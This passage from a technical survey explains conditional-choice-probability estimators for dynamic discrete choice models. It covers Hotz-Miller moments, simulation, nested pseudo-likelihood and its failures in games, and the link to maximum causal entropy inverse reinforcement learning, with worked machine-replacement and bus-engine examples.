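### What the choice of moments does to precision

Hotz and Miller's original estimator did not maximise a likelihood. It chose $\theta$ to make weighted sums of the prediction errors equal zero:

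$$\sum_t \sum_a H_a(s_t)\,\big[1\{a_t = a\} - \pi_\theta(a|s_t)\big] = 0$$

Each $H_a(s)$ is a list of $K$ weights, called instruments, which the analyst picks. Many choices of weights recover the true parameters with unlimited data, but some give much more precise estimates than others from a limited sample. Setting the derivative of $\ell$ to zero produces the same equation with $H_a(s)$ equal to the discounted features $z(s,a)$. The pseudo-likelihood estimator is therefore a moment estimator with $z(s,a)$ as its weights. These weights give the most influence to observations where the parameters most affect the choice.

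For example, suppose the analyst of the 1,700 machine-periods already knows $c$ and the transitions and needs to estimate only $R$. Instruments that put weight only on good machines give a large-sample standard error of about 0.14. The pseudo-likelihood also uses the worn machines, which reduces the standard error to about 0.08. An analyst using only the good machines would need three times as much data to match that. When both $R$ and $c$ are unknown, the choice between the two methods makes no difference, because two parameters can fit two replacement rates exactly.

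Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002), in *Swapping the Nested Fixed Point Algorithm*, showed that the pseudo-likelihood version of the CCP estimator is as precise as maximum likelihood in large samples. Economists had previously thought that CCP estimators necessarily gave up precision for speed. *CCP*, from the documentation of the Python package econirl, describes a test of the estimator on 1,000 simulated data sets with 20 states and three features. The average estimates were within 0.004 of the true parameters, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true values 94.2 to 96.3 per cent of the time. The test used the true transitions, so it leaves out any error from estimating them.

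### The contraceptive-choice study

Hotz and Miller first applied their method to 2,088 white married couples in the American National Fertility Survey, with 10,257 yearly choices between 1970 and 1975. Each year a couple could use no contraception (18 per cent of choices), use a temporary method such as the pill (74 per cent) or be sterilised (8 per cent). The state included both partners' ages and education and the age of every child, which gives far too many combinations to solve the model repeatedly or to count the choices made in each.

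Hotz and Miller smoothed the choice frequencies across similar couples and estimated the chance of a birth from the wife's age, her education and the couple's contraceptive method. Among wives who had not finished high school, the chance of a birth averaged about 25 per cent a year without contraception and 5 per cent with a temporary method. Because sterilisation is a terminal action, they needed CCPs only for the following year, with and without a new baby. The remaining estimation was no harder than a multinomial logit. Allowing for error in the first step hardly changed the standard errors.

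Each logit coefficient combined the pleasure a child gives at various ages with the cost of raising it, so the coefficients did not yet measure preferences. Hotz and Miller tried three ways of separating the two, and the data rejected all of them, even the most flexible (p = 0.0034). The implied yearly spending on a child was implausibly low, and the three estimates of the discount factor were −0.72, 0.05 and 0.65, all with large standard errors. The study showed that the computation was feasible but did not produce a credible account of what the couples wanted. It did cast doubt on earlier work. Economists had assumed that a child's costs and benefits are the same at every age, because maximum likelihood was too slow for richer models.

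### Simulating the discounted features

When there are too many states for linear systems, the analyst can estimate the discounted features from simulated paths instead, as Hotz, Miller and colleagues (1994) proposed in *A Simulation Estimator for Dynamic Models of Discrete Choice*. For $M$ paths of length $T$ that start with action $a$ in state $s$, the estimate is

$$\hat z_k(s,a) = \phi_k(s,a) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\beta^j\,\phi_k(s_j^m,a_j^m)$$

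The paths depend on how people behave, not on the trial reward, so the analyst draws them once and reuses them for every $\theta$. Reuse also keeps the fitting criterion smooth. Drawing new random paths for each trial reward would make the criterion jump, and a search based on derivatives would fail.

Simulation adds a term to the variance of the estimated reward, and doubling the number of paths halves that term. With very many paths, only the error from estimating the CCPs and transitions is left. Hotz and colleagues prove that even a single path per starting point is enough for the estimate to converge on the truth as the data grow, provided the simulated values enter the estimating equations linearly. They arrange this by matching log-odds instead of choices:

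$$\log\frac{\hat\pi(a|s)}{\hat\pi(a'|s)} \approx \sum_k\theta_k\big[\hat z_k(s,a) - \hat z_k(s,a')\big] + \hat z_0(s,a) - \hat z_0(s,a')$$

Errors in the simulated values then average out across observations, but not in the logit regression, because the softmax is curved. Suppose the true gap in value between keeping and replacing is 2.197, which implies a 90 per cent probability of keeping. If simulation error makes the gap 1 too high half the time and 1 too low the other half, the average predicted probability is 86 per cent. The logit version therefore needs enough simulated paths to make each value accurate.

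To avoid very long paths for patient people, Hotz and colleagues suggest stopping when a path returns to its starting state and treating that loop as if it repeated forever. They state that this gives the correct value on average, but it does not in the machine example. Replacing a good machine leads to another good machine, so the loop is one period long and contains no wear. This loop implies 0.90 discounted future replacements, but the correct number is 2.16.

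Hotz and colleagues tested their estimator on simulated data from Rust's bus-engine model, using 100 samples for each setting, a discount factor of 0.9 and paths of 50 periods. The table compares their average estimates, which use CCPs counted from the data, with those from full maximum likelihood.

| True replacement cost; mileage cost | Bus-months | Maximum likelihood | Simulation estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
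| 2; 0.09 | 10,000 | 2.015; 0.091 | 1.986; 0.071 |
| 2; 0.09 | 50,000 | 2.008; 0.091 | 1.996; 0.082 |
| 8; 0.09 | 10,000 | 8.041; 0.090 | 6.513; 0.066 |
| 8; 0.09 | 50,000 | 8.025; 0.090 | 7.582; 0.083 |

The errors came mainly from the rarity of replacements, not from simulation. When the researchers put the true replacement probabilities into the log-odds but still simulated everything else from estimates, the average replacement cost in the third row rose from 6.513 to 7.966. At a replacement cost of 8, the monthly chance of replacement starts at 0.03 per cent and stays below 1 per cent for the first 40 mileage bins. Many bins therefore contained no replacements, and the researchers had to drop them because their log-odds do not exist. Replacements happened to be more common in the remaining bins, which made replacement look cheaper than it was.

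Smoothing across neighbouring bins raised the estimate in the third row to 7.498 at the best bandwidth tried. The same bandwidth made the first row's estimate worse, lowering the mileage cost from 0.071 to 0.046, because most buses were in the first 20 bins and smoothing spread unreliable guesses over the nearly empty ones.

### Rewards that are not linear in their parameters

Suppose operating costs grow as $c\,x^\alpha$, where $x$ is mileage and both $c$ and $\alpha$ are unknown. The discounted feature now depends on $\alpha$, so the analyst can't calculate it just once. For each trial value of $\alpha$, they recompute the average reward in every state and multiply it by $(I-\beta F)^{-1}$. The inverse stays the same, so the analyst still avoids the most computationally intensive part of the work. With simulation, the analyst reuses the same paths and adds up the new rewards along them.

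The pseudo-likelihood may also stop being concave, in which case the search needs several starting points. In this example, the reward is linear in $c$ for any fixed $\alpha$, so the analyst can avoid this problem by running the simple logit for a range of values of $\alpha$ and keeping the fit with the highest pseudo-likelihood.

Changing the discount factor or the transitions takes more computation because both are part of the matrix, so analysts usually fix the discount factor in advance. Hotz and Miller could estimate it because their model has a terminal action, which let them avoid computing the matrix.

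### The cost compared with full inverse planning

Suppose the search in full inverse planning tries $J$ rewards, and value iteration takes $n$ sweeps for each. With dense transitions, that makes $Jn|A||S|^2$ multiplications. The linear systems of the two-step estimator can also be solved by repeated sweeps, which converge at the same rate. Since $F$ has already averaged over actions, a sweep takes only $|S|^2$ multiplications, and the total for $K+1$ systems is about $(K+1)n|S|^2$. The two-step estimator is cheaper by a factor of roughly

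$$\frac{J\,|A|}{K+1}$$

With 5 actions, 10 features and 200 trial rewards, the factor is 91. A well-built search that needs only 14 trials reduces it to about 6. In small problems, inverting the matrix directly takes on the order of $|S|^3$ operations and is faster than sweeping. The table uses the faster method in each case, with a discount factor of 0.99 and the same counting rules as before.

| Method | 1,000 states | 1,000,000 states |
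|---|---|---|
| Full inverse planning, 200 trial rewards | 800 billion | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Full inverse planning, 14 trial rewards | 56 billion | 1 × 10¹⁷ |
| Two-step estimator, 10 features | 1.1 billion | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ |

The logit search adds almost no computing time, since each evaluation with 1,000 states takes about 50,000 multiplications. With a million states and ten billion operations a second, the two-step estimator would take about two and a half weeks, which is still about twice as long as solving the planning problem once. Solving the full problem 200 times would take more than four years.

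## Does repeating the two steps improve the estimate?

The two-step estimator values the future using choice probabilities taken directly from the data, and these probabilities are noisy in states with few observations. The reward estimated in the second step implies a policy for every state, and this policy is a better estimate because it draws on all the data instead of a few visits to each state. The nested pseudo-likelihood (NPL) algorithm of Aguirregabiria and Mira replaces the original choice probabilities with this policy and estimates the reward again.

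### Swapping the two loops

Let $\Psi_\theta(\pi)$ stand for one step of policy iteration. It takes a policy $\pi$, finds its value under the reward $\theta$ by solving the linear system, and turns the resulting soft Q into new choice probabilities by the softmax rule. These are the best choices today for someone who will follow $\pi$ from tomorrow onwards. NPL then runs as follows:

1. Start with CCPs $\pi_0$, usually estimated from the data.
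2. Holding $\pi_{k-1}$ fixed, find the reward $\theta_k$ that maximises the pseudo-likelihood $\sum_t \log \Psi_\theta(\pi_{k-1})(a_t|s_t)$.
3. Compute new CCPs $\pi_k = \Psi_{\theta_k}(\pi_{k-1})$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the CCPs stop changing.

The first round is the two-step estimator. If the reward is linear in its parameters, step 2 is the same logit regression in every round, with new discounted features.

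In the nested fixed point algorithm, the outer loop searches over rewards and the inner loop solves the planning problem for each one. NPL swaps the loops, so the outer loop improves the policy one step at a time and the inner loop searches over rewards with the policy held fixed. Solving the planning problem exactly is wasteful while the trial reward is still far from the final estimate, so NPL solves it gradually as the estimate improves.

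The machine example shows how fast this can work. Suppose the analyst has data from the 1,700 machine-periods, knows the cost $c$ of running a worn machine, and needs to estimate only the replacement cost $R$. For the starting CCPs, the analyst assumes that the owner replaces the machine with probability 1/2 every period, instead of counting actual replacements.

| Round | Replacement rates used to value the future (good; worn) | Estimate of $R$ |
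|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500; 0.500 | 2.328 |
| 2 | 0.120; 0.382 | 2.819 |
| 3 | 0.100; 0.400 | 2.821 |

The third estimate is the one full inverse planning would give. Every round uses the data through the pseudo-likelihood, so even a bad starting policy leads to a fairly sensible reward. The policy implied by that reward is much closer to the true policy than the starting policy was.

When the CCPs stop changing, they satisfy $\pi = \Psi_\theta(\pi)$. Only the policy that solves the soft Bellman equation for $\theta$ does so. The analyst has therefore solved the planning problem exactly for the final reward, without having solved it for any earlier one.

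That does not yet make $\theta$ the maximum likelihood estimate. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the optimal policy under $\theta$. Differentiating $\pi_\theta = \Psi_\theta(\pi_\theta)$ gives

$$\frac{d\pi_\theta}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial \Psi}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial \Psi}{\partial \pi}\,\frac{d\pi_\theta}{d\theta}$$

The true likelihood depends on the whole right-hand side, because changing the reward also changes how the person will behave later. The pseudo-likelihood holds later behaviour fixed, so it depends only on the first term. The two have the same derivative because $\partial\Psi/\partial\pi$ is zero at the optimal policy. Aguirregabiria and Mira found that their estimates from the two algorithms matched to twelve significant digits before they could explain why, and this prompted the paper. If the likelihood has several peaks, NPL may stop at one of the lower ones, and the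 search in full inverse planning may do the same.

### The zero Jacobian property

The Jacobian in question is the matrix of derivatives $\partial\Psi/\partial\pi$. To see why it vanishes, start from the value of following any policy $\pi$, optimal or not:

$$V_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\big[Q_\pi(s,a) - \log\pi(a|s)\big]$$

Now change the policy slightly, by $d\pi(a|s)$. The value changes by

$$dV(s) = \sum_a d\pi(a|s)\,\big[Q_\pi(s,a) - \log\pi(a|s) - 1\big] + \beta\sum_{s'} F(s,s')\,dV(s')$$

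where $F$ is the matrix of transitions under the policy. At the softmax policy, $Q(s,a) - \log\pi(a|s)$ equals $V(s)$ for every action, so the bracket is the same number for all of them. The changes $d\pi(a|s)$ add up to zero because probabilities always sum to one. The first sum is therefore zero, which leaves $dV = \beta F\,dV$. Discounting makes $dV = 0$ the only solution. If the value does not move, neither does the soft Q or the next policy, and so $\partial\Psi/\partial\pi = 0$.

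The softmax policy maximises its own value when the entropy bonus is included, so a small change to the policy hardly changes that value. If the machine's owner replaced good machines 11 per cent of the time instead of the optimal 10, the value of a good machine would fall by 0.003. At 20 per cent it would fall by 0.25, which is more than eighty times the loss for an error ten times as large. Aguirregabiria and Mira prove this insensitivity to small changes for general shock distributions, under the same conditions as Hotz and Miller's inversion theorem.

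The estimated reward is therefore also stable. If the analyst fits the owner's log-odds of 2.197 and 0.405 exactly, but values the future as if good machines were replaced 11 per cent of the time, the estimate of $R$ moves from 2.8211 to 2.8208.

The protection depends on valuing the whole policy. The shorter formula for renewal actions lacks this protection because it uses the logarithm of a single CCP, which is not at a maximum of any function. The same one-percentage-point error in that formula lowers $R$ to 2.778, a shift about 180 times as large. Finite dependence saves computation, but it generally makes the estimate more sensitive to noise in the first step.

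### Is one round already efficient?

The equation that the pseudo-likelihood estimate satisfies is

$$\sum_t\sum_a z(s_t,a)\,\big[1\{a_t=a\} - \Psi_\theta(\hat\pi)(a|s_t)\big] = 0$$

where $z(s,a)$ are the discounted features. Errors in $\hat\pi$ enter in two places. They distort the predicted probabilities, but by the zero Jacobian property this has no first-order effect at the true reward. They also distort the weights $z$, but the weights multiply prediction errors that average zero at the true reward, so a slightly wrong weight does not bias the sum. Statisticians call an equation with this insensitivity an orthogonal score.

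In large samples, and with known transitions, the variance of the two-step estimate (multiplied by the sample size) is

$$\Omega^{-1} + \Omega^{-1} C\,\Sigma\,C^{\top}\Omega^{-1}$$

Here $\Omega$ is the information about the reward in one observation, $\Sigma$ is the corresponding variance of the estimated CCPs, and $C$ measures how strongly errors in the CCPs affect the estimating equation. The first term is the variance of maximum likelihood. The second is the variance added by noise in the first step, which is zero for a single agent because $C = 0$.

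The same argument applies to each later round. For any fixed number of rounds, the estimate has the same large-sample variance as partial maximum likelihood, the version of full inverse planning that estimates the transitions separately. Errors in the estimated transitions add the same amount to this variance however many rounds are run. Estimating the transitions and the reward jointly could be more precise than any of these methods.

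The first step need not be very accurate. *Sequential Estimation of Structural Models with Fixed Point Constraint* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2007) notes that the result holds if the error in the CCPs shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of observations. The square of such an error shrinks faster than the sampling noise in the estimated reward, which shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. This matters when states are continuous, because smoothed estimates of the CCPs usually converge more slowly than simple counts.

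Rawat and Rust nevertheless describe the CCP estimator as less efficient than full inverse planning, because the first-step CCPs are noisy, and present NPL as the remedy. The theorem contradicts this if "efficient" refers to variance in large samples. In their formulas, the CCP estimator computes the discounted features before the search, while NPL computes the value of the observed policy under each trial reward. When the reward is linear, both are the same logit regression, so the first round of NPL is the CCP estimator.

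Their warning does hold in two other situations, and repeating the steps is useful in both. One is when Hotz and Miller's original estimator uses badly chosen weights, such as those that ignored the worn machines. The other is when the sample is small and errors in the CCPs are large enough for their squares to matter.

### The bus-engine simulations

In a 1999 working-paper version of their article, Aguirregabiria and Mira measured the small-sample loss in simulations based on Rust's bus-engine model. They set the replacement cost to 10.47, the mileage cost to 0.58 and the monthly discount factor to 0.9999, and divided mileage into 200 states. They drew 500 samples for each setting. The table gives the average absolute error in the replacement cost, with the standard deviation of the estimates in brackets.

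| Observations | Starting CCPs | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | Smoothed frequencies | 1.48 (1.83) | 1.31 (1.71) | 1.30 (1.70) | 1.30 (1.70) |
| 5,000 | Smoothed frequencies | 1.03 (1.28) | 0.79 (1.00) | 0.79 (0.99) | 0.78 (0.99) |
| 10,000 | Smoothed frequencies | 0.84 (1.06) | 0.63 (0.79) | 0.63 (0.78) | 0.63 (0.78) |
| 5,000 | Random numbers | 3.11 (1.62) | 0.79 (0.96) | 0.78 (0.99) | 0.78 (0.99) |

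The second round removed almost all the excess error, and further rounds made little difference. Estimates of the mileage cost followed the same pattern. With 10,000 observations, their average error fell from 0.078 after one round to 0.052 after two, practically the same as the error from maximum likelihood.

In the last row, the starting CCPs were random numbers between 0 and 1. After one round, the average error in the mileage cost was 4.20, seven times the true value. After two rounds, it was 0.076, compared with 0.066 for maximum likelihood. Aguirregabiria and Mira added this experiment because a model with one state variable and two actions is easy to smooth, which might have made the other results look too good.

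The one-round estimator became less precise relative to maximum likelihood as the sample grew. Its variance for the replacement cost was 17 per cent higher with 2,500 observations, 66 per cent higher with 5,000 and 81 per cent higher with 10,000. By the theorem, this gap eventually closes if the CCPs converge fast enough, but 10,000 bus-months were evidently not enough. A likely cause is smoothing, which blurs differences between neighbouring mileages and introduces a bias that shrinks slowly. The large-sample result therefore does not justify stopping after one round with a data set of this size.

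The second round helps so much because its CCPs incorporate the assumed form of the reward and the assumed distribution of the shocks, which the starting frequencies do not. The extra precision therefore depends on those assumptions being right.

Aguirregabiria and Mira timed both methods on Rust's actual data, using a model with 500 states and a 233 MHz Pentium. With two reward parameters, NPL converged in 51 seconds when it started from smoothed frequencies and 80 seconds when it started from random numbers. The nested fixed point algorithm took 955 seconds when it started from parameters of zero and averaged 553 seconds from better guesses. The ratios between the two methods' times were similar with four parameters.

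Policy steps took up nearly all the computing time, at about 16 or 17 seconds each in either algorithm. NPL needed three to five steps, and the nested algorithm needed 34 to 59. A second round therefore took about as long as the first, and it brought most of the benefit of full maximum likelihood. Iskhakov and colleagues' fast version of the nested algorithm also needed about 55 policy steps, though with a different discount factor, so a badly built search does not explain the nested algorithm's higher counts.

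By the earlier operation counts, three rounds with 1,000 states and 10 features take about 3.3 billion multiplications, slightly fewer than solving the planning problem once by policy iteration. With a million states, each extra round adds two and a half weeks.

Kasahara and Shimotsu (2008), in *Pseudo-likelihood estimation and bootstrap inference for structural discrete Markov decision models*, explain why so few rounds are enough. Let $e_k$ be the distance between the CCPs after round $k$ and those that maximum likelihood implies. For a single agent, up to constant factors,

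$$e_k \lesssim n^{-1/2}\,e_{k-1} + e_{k-1}^2$$

The squared term comes from the zero Jacobian property. The other term appears because prediction errors in a finite sample do not average to exactly zero, so wrong weights have a small effect. With 10,000 observations, a starting distance of 0.1 and constants equal to one, the distance falls to 0.011 after one round, 0.0002 after two and about 0.000002 after three.

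Kasahara and Shimotsu also designed a version that lacks the first term and converges quadratically. They used the quick rounds for bootstrapping, which repeats the estimation on many artificial samples to measure its uncertainty. In simulations of the bus-engine model, this gave better confidence intervals than the usual large-sample formulas, particularly for predictions of how behaviour would change under a new policy.

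NPL can also help when people differ in a permanent trait that the analyst cannot see. The observed frequencies then mix several policies, so counting gives no direct estimate of any of them. Aguirregabiria and Mira point out that NPL can start from guesses for each type of person and still reach the maximum likelihood estimate.

### Several interacting agents

Everything so far concerns one person in an environment that does not respond strategically. When firms compete, each firm's payoff also depends on what the others do. Economists model this as a dynamic game in equilibrium, meaning that every firm's policy is optimal given its rivals' policies. The CCPs now cover all the firms, and $\Psi_\theta(\pi)$ gives each firm's best response to those CCPs.

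A firm's own policy still maximises its own value, so small errors in that policy have no first-order effect on the value. But its rivals' policies maximise the rivals' values, not the firm's. If a rival becomes slightly more likely to enter a market, the firm's value falls in proportion to the change. The Jacobian is therefore no longer zero, and the two-step variance again includes the noise term. NPL is also no longer as precise as maximum likelihood, however many rounds the analyst runs.

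Martin Pesendorfer and Philipp Schmidt-Dengler showed in 2010 that it can even converge to the wrong answer. In their example there are two firms and no state variables. Near the equilibrium, each firm's probability of being active is

$$\pi_1 = 1 + \theta\,\pi_2, \qquad \pi_2 = 1 + \theta\,\pi_1$$

with $\theta$ between −10 and −1. If the true value is −2, both firms are active a third of the time. Suppose sampling error gives starting CCPs of 0.343 and 0.323. Re-estimating $\theta$ barely changes it, because one error is positive and the other negative. The update then gives the first firm about $1 - 2\times 0.323 = 0.354$ and the second about $1 - 2\times 0.343 = 0.314$. The gap between them has doubled from 0.02 to 0.04, and after three rounds it is about 0.15. The sequence ends at one of two false solutions unless the starting CCPs are exactly equal, which real data almost never provide.

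In *Sequential Estimation of Structural Models with a Fixed Point Constraint*, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009) derive a general condition for convergence. Close to the solution $\hat\pi$, each round changes the error approximately according to

$$\pi_k - \hat\pi \approx M\,\frac{\partial\Psi}{\partial\pi}\,(\pi_{k-1} - \hat\pi)$$

where the matrix $M$ removes the part of the error that re-estimating the reward absorbs. NPL converges from a nearby start if every eigenvalue of $M\,\partial\Psi/\partial\pi$ is smaller than one in absolute value. If any is larger, errors in that direction grow from round to round. A model usually has many more CCPs than reward parameters, so $M$ removes little and the outcome depends mainly on $\partial\Psi/\partial\pi$. For a single agent that matrix is zero and the condition always holds. In the two-firm example the largest eigenvalue is 2.

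This condition applies only near the solution and guarantees nothing about distant starting points. Kasahara and Shimotsu recommend trying several starting points when the first-step estimates are unreliable.

In a simulated market with three firms that decide each period whether to operate, the strength of competition determined whether NPL converged. At a competition parameter of 2, the largest eigenvalue of the full matrix was 0.59, and with 8,000 observations NPL reduced the root-mean-square error in that parameter from 0.169 after one round to 0.113 after 50. At a parameter of 4, the eigenvalue was 1.18. The error fell from 0.094 after one round to 0.071 after two, but by round 25 it had risen to 0.159, higher than after the first round. By then the estimates had begun to alternate between two values.

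The same thing happens with real data. Kasahara and Shimotsu mention in a 2008 draft of the paper that Allan Collard-Wexler applied NPL to the entry and exit of ready-mix concrete plants and found that the CCPs cycled without settling.

### Repairing the iteration

The simplest repair that Kasahara and Shimotsu propose is to move only part of the way in each round. They replace the updated CCPs by the weighted geometric average

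$$\Psi_\theta(\pi)^{\alpha}\,\pi^{1-\alpha}$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. This leaves the solutions unchanged and adds almost no computation, since for given CCPs the same $\theta$ maximises the pseudo-likelihood. In the three-firm market with a competition parameter of 4, it cut the largest eigenvalue from 1.18 to 0.80, and the error after 50 rounds fell from 0.161 to 0.035.

Smaller steps help when the iteration swings from one side of the solution to the other, but not when the errors keep growing in the same direction. In the two-firm example, the gap between the firms would still grow in every round, by a factor of $1+\alpha$ instead of 2.

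For such cases, Kasahara and Shimotsu suggest finding the few directions in which errors grow and taking a Newton step along them, while updating the other directions as usual. A Newton step uses derivatives to form a linear approximation and moves to its solution. The modified iteration converges under much more general conditions, but the analyst has to compute the Jacobian and its main eigenvectors at least once, which takes a lot of computation when there are many states. Another variant applies $\Psi$ several times before re-estimating the reward. When the underlying iteration is stable, this speeds up convergence and brings the variance closer to that of maximum likelihood. Both variants reduced the error to about 0.03 in the market where ordinary NPL failed.

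Dearing and Blevins (2019), in *Efficient and Convergent Sequential Pseudo-Likelihood Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games*, propose an estimator for games that uses a full Newton step, accounting for changes in rivals' CCPs. For a single agent, policy iteration is Newton's method applied to the soft Bellman equation, which is why NPL works so well there. In a game, NPL's combined update is no longer a Newton step because each firm responds as if its rivals' current CCPs were fixed.

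Let $v$ collect the soft Q of all the firms, and let $\Phi(\theta,v)$ be the right-hand side of their soft Bellman equations when each firm expects its rivals to follow the softmax rule. An equilibrium satisfies $G(\theta,v) = v - \Phi(\theta,v) = 0$. In each round the predicted choice probabilities come from

$$v_{k-1} - A^{-1}\,G(\theta, v_{k-1})$$

where $A$ is the matrix of derivatives of $G$ with respect to $v$, calculated at the previous estimates and held fixed during the search over $\theta$. Changing $v_{k-1}$ by a small amount $dv$ near the equilibrium changes this expression by $dv - A^{-1}A\,dv = 0$. The estimator therefore has a zero Jacobian by construction, whatever the game. In the two-firm example, the analogous step for the probabilities would take both firms straight to one third once $\theta$ is correct, because the equations are linear.

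Dearing and Blevins prove that every round of their estimator is as precise as maximum likelihood in large samples. Further rounds bring the estimate closer to the maximum likelihood estimate for the actual sample, even at equilibria where NPL diverges. Convergence is nearly superlinear, so in large samples each round removes almost all of the remaining gap. The equilibrium must be regular, meaning that $A$ is invertible there, and all the data must come from the same equilibrium.

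Each round has the same form as the two-step estimator. When the reward is linear in its parameters, $\Phi$ is too, and each round consists of solving linear systems once and then running a logit or probit regression. The systems are larger than in NPL because they cover all the firms together instead of one at a time. This makes each round slower in big games, but the estimator needs fewer rounds, and it converged in less total time than NPL in games that were not too large. As with a single agent, most of the improvement came in the first few rounds.

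An older alternative also achieves full precision in games. Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler's minimum-distance estimator chooses the reward whose predicted CCPs are closest to the observed ones, and Federico Bugni and Jackson Bunting later extended it to several rounds. Dearing and Blevins calculate from Bugni and Bunting's timings that it took 12 to 26 times as long per round as NPL, in a game with only two players, two actions and four states. It updates the CCPs between rounds as NPL does, so it may become unstable at the same equilibria, though nobody had yet worked out how it behaves over many rounds.

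## How do inverse RL and soft Q-learning use the same idea?

Machine-learning researchers derived the same likelihood as the nested fixed point algorithm without assuming hidden shocks. They also found their own ways to avoid repeated planning, which use the same relation between choice probabilities and values that Hotz and Miller used.

### Matching feature counts

Suppose again that the reward is linear in known features $\phi_k$, with weights $\theta_k$. Two policies with the same expected discounted total of every feature then earn the same reward, so a robot can do as well as a demonstrator by matching the demonstrator's totals, without knowing the weights. Usually many policies match, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing one. Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, proposed choosing the most random one. "Causal" means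 that each action may depend on the states reached so far but not on those still to come. A 2008 version also counted the randomness of the transitions. Rawat and Rust note that this biases the model towards risk-seeking.

With discounting, the problem is to choose the policy that maximises

$$E_\pi \sum_t \beta^t\big[-\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad E_\pi\sum_t\beta^t\phi_k(s_t,a_t) = m_k \ \text{ for every } k$$

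where $m_k$ is the observed total of feature $k$, averaged over the recorded paths. Attaching a Lagrange multiplier $\theta_k$ to each constraint gives

$$E_\pi \sum_t \beta^t\Big[\sum_k\theta_k\phi_k(s_t,a_t) - \log\pi(a_t|s_t)\Big] - \sum_k\theta_k m_k$$

The first term is a discounted reward plus an entropy bonus, so the multipliers act as reward weights. For given weights, the best policy is the softmax of the soft Q, and the first term equals $V_\theta(s_0)$, the value of the starting state. The remaining step is to choose the weights that minimise $V_\theta(s_0) - \sum_k\theta_k m_k$.

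To compare this with the likelihood, write out the soft Q in $\log\pi_\theta = Q_\theta - V_\theta$:

$$\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t) = r_\theta(s_t,a_t) + \beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s_t,a_t)V_\theta(s') - V_\theta(s_t)$$

We multiply by $\beta^t$ and add up over a path. If states follow one another in the record as often as the transition probabilities predict, each expected future value cancels the next period's $-V_\theta$ on average, leaving only $\sum_k\theta_k m_k - V_\theta(s_0)$. Maximising this log-likelihood is therefore the same as solving the entropy problem.

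*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) uses a finite horizon without discounting, which makes this objective the ordinary log-likelihood. With discounting, the objective gives later choices less weight, whereas the nested fixed point algorithm weights all choices equally. Both versions recover the same reward weights from unlimited data if the model is right. In a long record with stable state frequencies, the values also cancel in the ordinary likelihood when we average it per period.

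The gradient follows from the same expression. By the zero Jacobian property, the derivative of $V_\theta(s_0)$ with respect to $\theta_k$ is just the expected total of feature $k$, so the gradient of the log-likelihood is

$$m_k - E_{\pi_\theta}\sum_t\beta^t\phi_k(s_t,a_t)$$

or observed minus predicted feature counts. For example, the owner of a good machine who replaces good machines 10 per cent of the time and worn ones 40 per cent can expect 2.40 discounted replacements and 2.81 discounted periods of running a worn machine. Suppose the analyst tries $R = 2.197$ and $c = 1.792$, the costs inferred earlier by ignoring the future. Solving the soft Bellman equation for these costs gives replacement rates of 17 and 70 per cent, with 3.51 replacements and 1.00 worn periods. The predicted owner replaces too often, so the gradient raises $R$ and lowers $c$, towards the correct 2.821 and 1.168.

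Each gradient step needs a backward pass through the model to solve for the soft Q, and a forward pass to follow the state probabilities from the start and add up the features. $V_\theta(s_0)$ is a maximum over policies of functions that are linear in the weights, so it is convex, and the log-likelihood in this form is concave. The search therefore can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global. The ordinary discounted likelihood may not be concave when the record is short or its state frequencies are changing.

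Ziebart and colleagues also show that the maximum-entropy policy has the smallest worst-case prediction loss among policies consistent with the feature counts. On this reading, the entropy reflects the analyst's caution, so the analyst doesn't have to assume that people enjoy randomising. But the weights then only summarise behaviour, and treating them as preferences needs a further assumption.

### One formula, three reference policies

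Sharma, Kitani and Groeger (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities*, pointed out that the recursion for Gumbel shocks is the same as Ziebart's. They used this to bring Hotz and Miller's method into inverse reinforcement learning. Their algorithm computes the value of the observed policy the same way the two-step estimator does, which avoids a backward pass for each trial reward. It still needs a forward pass for each one to predict the feature counts.

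Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, went further and wrote all the main methods in one form. Take any reference policy $\tilde\pi$ and compute the soft Q of an action for someone who will follow $\tilde\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q_\theta^{\tilde\pi}(s,a) = r_\theta(s,a) + \beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\sum_{a'}\tilde\pi(a'|s')\big[Q_\theta^{\tilde\pi}(s',a') - \log\tilde\pi(a'|s')\big]$$

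The fitted policy $\pi_\theta$ is the softmax of $Q_\theta^{\tilde\pi}$, and every method looks for the $\theta$ that makes the observed actions most likely under it. The methods differ only in the reference policy:

- In full inverse planning, whether by maximum causal entropy or the nested fixed point algorithm, $\tilde\pi$ is the fitted policy $\pi_\theta$ itself, so it changes with every trial reward.
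- In the two-step estimator, $\tilde\pi$ is the policy estimated from the data.
- In NPL, $\tilde\pi$ is the estimated policy in the first round and the previous round's fitted policy after that.

The gradient also has a common form:

$$\sum_t\Big[\frac{\partial Q_\theta^{\tilde\pi}(s_t,a_t)}{\partial\theta} - \sum_a\pi_\theta(a|s_t)\frac{\partial Q_\theta^{\tilde\pi}(s_t,a)}{\partial\theta}\Big]$$

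For a linear reward, the derivatives are the discounted features under the reference policy. If the reference policy is fixed, the analyst computes them once and needs no backward or forward pass during the search. In full inverse planning the reference policy changes with $\theta$, but the formula still holds because of the zero Jacobian property.

At the wrong costs of 2.197 and 1.792, full inverse planning predicts replacement rates of 17.3 and 70.2 per cent, while the two-step estimator predicts 18.6 and 73.8 per cent. At the correct costs, both predict 10 and 40 per cent.

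With a linear reward, full inverse planning uses only the feature counts from the observed choices, and a few demonstrations may be enough to estimate them. The two-step estimator and NPL also need a reasonable estimate of the policy in individual states.

### Soft Q-learning and the missing level

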